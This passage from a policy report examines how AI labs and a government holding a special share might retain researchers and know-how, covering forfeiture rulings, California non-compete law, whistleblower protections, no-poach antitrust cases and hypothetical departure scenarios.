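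The court extended this rule to employees' share awards in *LKQ v. Rutledge* in December 2024. Debevoise (2024) notes that the rule applies even to benefits the company has already paid out, so an employer could demand the money back after the employee has sold her shares. Brennecke says the court left open whether it would enforce an extreme version.

A third Delaware ruling concerned ordinary restrictions in a share agreement. A fire-safety company dismissed an executive for cause, and he forfeited his shares. A lower court decided that the restrictions had lapsed because he had received nothing in return. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed this on 3 February 2026, as Rutz (2026) reported in *Del. High Court Revives Noncompete Over Forfeited Equity*. Fisher Phillips' *Employers Get a Win on Enforceability of Equity-Linked Restrictive Covenants in Delaware* explains that the court held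 that the bargain should be valued as of when he signed. An executive who loses her shares could therefore still be bound by the restrictions that came with them, if a court finds those restrictions enforceable.

A term that takes away employees' shares if they join a competitor is of little use to a lab in San Francisco, because California's courts would probably treat it as an unlawful penalty, as they did with the loss of a pension in 1965. California law also generally lets an employee who lives and works there reject a term that moves her disputes to another state's courts or applies another state's law, unless her own lawyer negotiated it. A Delaware court might still side with the lab, but a lab relying on that would risk a lawsuit from every researcher it penalised.

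Even where forfeiture is lawful, it only raises the price again. In the example above, a rival would have to offer $40 million instead of $30 million.

### Contract terms and whistleblowers

A lab can use notice periods, invention assignment and confidentiality terms with all its staff, including those in California.

Notice periods work best in London, where they can be combined with garden leave. In California, a lab can offer to pay a departing employee during a notice period, as xAI apparently did with Jimmy Fraiture before he joined OpenAI. This is fairly cheap and gives the lab time to check its logs. But it depends on the employee's willingness to wait, and a Californian court might treat a long compulsory notice period as a non-compete.

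An invention assignment clause gives the employer ownership of what an employee invents in her job. It stops her from patenting the lab's training method herself or selling it to a start-up. California law excludes inventions that she makes in her own time without the lab's equipment or secrets, unless they relate to the lab's business or result from her work there. Most of an AI researcher's ideas will relate to the lab's business.

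Some employers have also tried to claim what people invent after they leave. In *Whitewater West v. Alleshouse* (2020), an engineer who had designed artificial surfing attractions left and started a competing company. A federal appeals court held that the clause claiming the engineer's later inventions was void under California's ban on non-competes. A lab can therefore own what a researcher invents while working there, but not what she later invents for a rival.

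Confidentiality terms protect secrets for as long as they remain secret, but a court may not enforce them if they are too broad. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce terms that would have kept a former employee out of his field, securities trading. A court is more likely to enforce a promise not to reveal a particular data mixture than a promise not to use anything learned at the lab.

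These terms must also leave room for whistleblowers. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if she does it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. If her employer doesn't mention this protection in her contract, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her under the act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to it.

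The federal immunity has a large gap for AI, because building a dangerous model may not break any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers part of the gap. It protects staff at frontier developers who tell certain authorities or managers about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if those staff are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with no safety duties who notices the same danger may not qualify.

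OpenAI's exit agreements show how a lab can damage itself by demanding too much silence. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it had never taken back shares anyone had earned and would not, and it released most former staff from the promise. In July whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had discouraged staff from going to regulators.

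The promise not to criticise did little to protect OpenAI's know-how. A former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how it trains a model, and separate confidentiality terms already covered OpenAI's secrets. The promise mainly restricted information the public might want. A government with a special share would want the same information, since it has few other ways to learn what happens inside the lab.

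It isn't always clear whether a disclosure is a leak or a warning. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, they reportedly worked on safety and allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. Nobody has said publicly what the material was. If it was a training method, most labs would have dismissed them too. If it was evidence of a danger, the federal immunity would not clearly have protected them, because the organisation was neither a government body nor their lawyer.

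A special share could make this choice easier for staff by naming an official who may receive safety reports and knows enough about the technology to understand them. Researchers would then have a clearer alternative to reporting to an outside group, and the lab's secrets would be less likely to spread.

### Why labs can't agree not to hire from each other

Labs could keep their staff most directly by promising not to hire from one another, but such agreements are illegal in almost every jurisdiction relevant to this report. They would probably work, and they would cost the labs almost nothing.

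In the 2000s, several Silicon Valley companies agreed not to cold-call one another's employees. The US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over these agreements in 2010, and it brought a similar case against Lucasfilm. Court records include a 2007 exchange in which Steve Jobs complained that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, and Google said it would dismiss the recruiter. The companies settled with the department without paying a fine and promised to stop.

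About 64,000 technical employees then sued for lost pay. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million, which the judge rejected as too low, and in 2015 the court approved $415 million. Apple or Google could easily afford the settlements, which together came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees. Since 2016, however, the Justice Department has treated a simple agreement not to hire as a possible crime, so an executive who makes one risks prison.

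Competition law treats no-poach agreements, in which employers agree not to recruit each other's staff, more harshly than non-competes because the employees never agree to them and usually don't know they exist. Employees therefore have no chance to refuse or ask for more money, as an engineer can when asked to sign a non-compete.

The European Union's first case against a no-hire agreement is especially relevant to a special share because it arose from a minority shareholding. Delivery Hero, a food delivery company, bought a non-controlling 16% stake in its competitor Glovo. The shareholders' agreement barred each company from hiring certain employees of the other, according to Open Markets Institute's *European Commission Hits Fair Competition Milestone with Enforcements Against Delivery Companies* (2025). The arrangement soon covered all categories of workers, according to The Brussels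 Times' *Commission to fine two meal delivery companies for cartel behaviour* (2025).

The European Commission fined the two companies €329 million in total in June 2025, about two-thirds of it for Delivery Hero to pay. The conduct began in July 2018 and ended four years later, after Delivery Hero took control of Glovo, according to Taylor Wessing's *Two firsts for the EU Commission* (2025). The fines also covered sharing sensitive information and dividing up national markets, so they don't show what a no-hire agreement alone would cost. The Commission opened the case itself, using information from national authorities and its own whistleblowing tool, according to Reed Smith.

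A government that holds a special share does not normally compete with the lab, so the share alone doesn't create this problem. But if a government held special shares in two labs and wrote into both charters that neither may hire from the other, the labs would have the same no-hire agreement, arranged through a shared shareholder. In the United States, they would need a federal law to protect them, and a request from an official would not be enough.

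A lab may still decide on its own not to recruit from a particular rival, as long as the two have no understanding about it. Labs working on a real joint project can sometimes agree not to poach the people assigned to it, if the restriction is narrow and temporary. A lab can also require new hires to certify that they have brought no files from their former employer, which protects that employer's secrets and leaves the researcher free to move.

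### Duties attached to the special share

A government that can't stop people from leaving can still impose duties on the lab through the terms of its special share. Four such duties would be useful.

The lab could be required to meet a security standard. Some labs already refer to one voluntarily. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2 of RAND's earlier framework on model weights. But a company can change a standard it sets for itself. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its safety policy so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The old version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. If the terms of a special share had included the standard, the company would have needed the holder's consent to weaken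 it.

The terms could not just require "RAND level 3", because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their levels are not a complete standard. The drafter would need requirements an auditor can check, such as keeping a list of everyone who can open each training recipe, and searching the last 90 days of a key employee's logs within a day of her resignation. Another RAND study, of security rules in seven American regimes, warned that very strict requirements can hold back innovation and make it harder for small firms to compete.

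The second duty would be to tell the government when a key researcher resigns, perhaps within one working day. The government could then check that the lab had searched her logs, or notice that ten people from one team were going to the same company. The notice should not go to a shareholder that also has an interest in a rival, because the rival could use it to decide whom to recruit. Officials should also be barred from using the notice to restrict her travel, since that would make the list of key staff start to resemble China's.

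Under the third, the lab would need consent to license technology to a company that hires its staff, or to waive claims against that company. Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the obvious example. The requirement should also cover settlements, since they give up claims too. A government with this right in Waymo could have rejected the terms that Waymo accepted from Uber. The drawback is that the lab would lose some freedom to end a lawsuit when it wants to, and the other side would know that the lab can't settle alone.

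The fourth, a duty to enforce the lab's rights, is the hardest to draft. A lab may prefer to ignore a theft because the thief's new employer is also the lab's cloud provider. But if it has to sue whenever someone leaves in suspicious circumstances, it will bring cases as weak as xAI's and may have to pay the other side's legal fees. A better term would require the lab to preserve the evidence, investigate quickly and get an independent lawyer's opinion, and to sue only if the lawyer thinks the case is strong. It would have to exclude protected whistleblowers, because otherwise the government would be forcing the lab to sue people for talking to officials.

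These duties also need different remedies from an ownership veto. A charter can void a waiver that the lab signs without consent, just as US Steel's charter voids some decisions made without consent, but it can't void a missed log check, because there is nothing to undo. The government would instead need a right to send in an auditor at the company's expense, or fines large enough to matter. It would also need staff who can tell a good security system from a bad one, and it would be competing with the labs to hire them.

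### One lab and five departures

Suppose a lab worth $200 billion has 1,000 technical staff, 800 in San Francisco and 200 in London. A government holds a special share with all four duties. The lab divides its know-how into ten compartments. Most staff have access to two, and 20 leaders have access to all ten.

A San Francisco researcher resigns on Friday to join a rival. The lab closes her accounts, searches her logs and offers her more shares, but the rival matches the offer. The lab also tells the government, but there is no sale for it to approve. She starts on Monday with her skill and whatever she remembers from two compartments. If she had worked in London, garden leave might have kept her away for six months, by which time her recipes would be worth much less to another leading lab.

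Compartmentation works much less well against a group, such as thirty people who leave together to found a start-up. If the lab had ten compartments and assigned each person two at random, five leavers would together have had access to about seven, and thirty would almost certainly have had access to all ten. People who leave together have usually worked together, so the thirty might instead know only two compartments, but they would know them very well, and the lab might have too few people left to continue that work.

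They also give up their unvested shares, and the start-up can't offer them anything as easy to sell in return. The start-up has no weights and few chips, so it may ask the lab for a licence or an investment. The government can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it, but it can't stop the thirty from raising money elsewhere and using what they know. Investors have been generous to well-known founders such as David Silver.

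A rival offers jobs to sixty people and proposes to pay the lab $1 billion for a licence and a waiver. The special share is most useful here, because the rival wants something from the lab itself. The waiver needs the government's consent whether or not the sixty count as a business under the test that the British regulator applied to Microsoft. The government could allow the licence but refuse to let the lab waive claims over stolen files. It could also ask the rival to delay the start dates of people who know the newest recipes, if those people agree and the rival keeps them away from its own work in the meantime. If the government refuses everything, the investors lose $1 billion and some of the sixty will probably still leave, taking their skill with them. The rival would then risk a lawsuit, because it would have no waiver.

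A researcher in San Francisco takes a job with a lab in another country. The ownership veto doesn't apply, because the lab hasn't moved her post. American export controls might restrict what she can say about chip design, but they generally don't cover training methods. Her old lab can sue in California, but a foreign court may not enforce the order. The compartments and log checks matter more in her case than in any of the others because they take effect before she leaves, though she still takes her skill and memory with her.

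The last to leave is a founder who owns 4% of the lab. She sells her shares to outside investors for $8 billion, resigns, and joins a rival a month later. The sale doesn't change who controls the lab, so an ownership veto that covers only changes of control doesn't apply. The exception to California's noncompete ban for people who sell a business almost certainly doesn't apply either. Vesting gives her no reason to stay, since she has already earned the shares.

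The government could have prepared for this by asking the founders for a separate agreement when it received the special share. A founder could promise to give six months' notice before selling a large stake, or not to sell for several years. The restriction would have to apply in the same way wherever she worked next, so that it didn't penalize her for joining a competitor. It would delay her payment for the shares and might make her less likely to leave.

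But it wouldn't stop her from resigning, and she would take more knowledge with her than any of the others. She could open all ten compartments, and she knows what the lab plans to try next year and which of its researchers are worth hiring.
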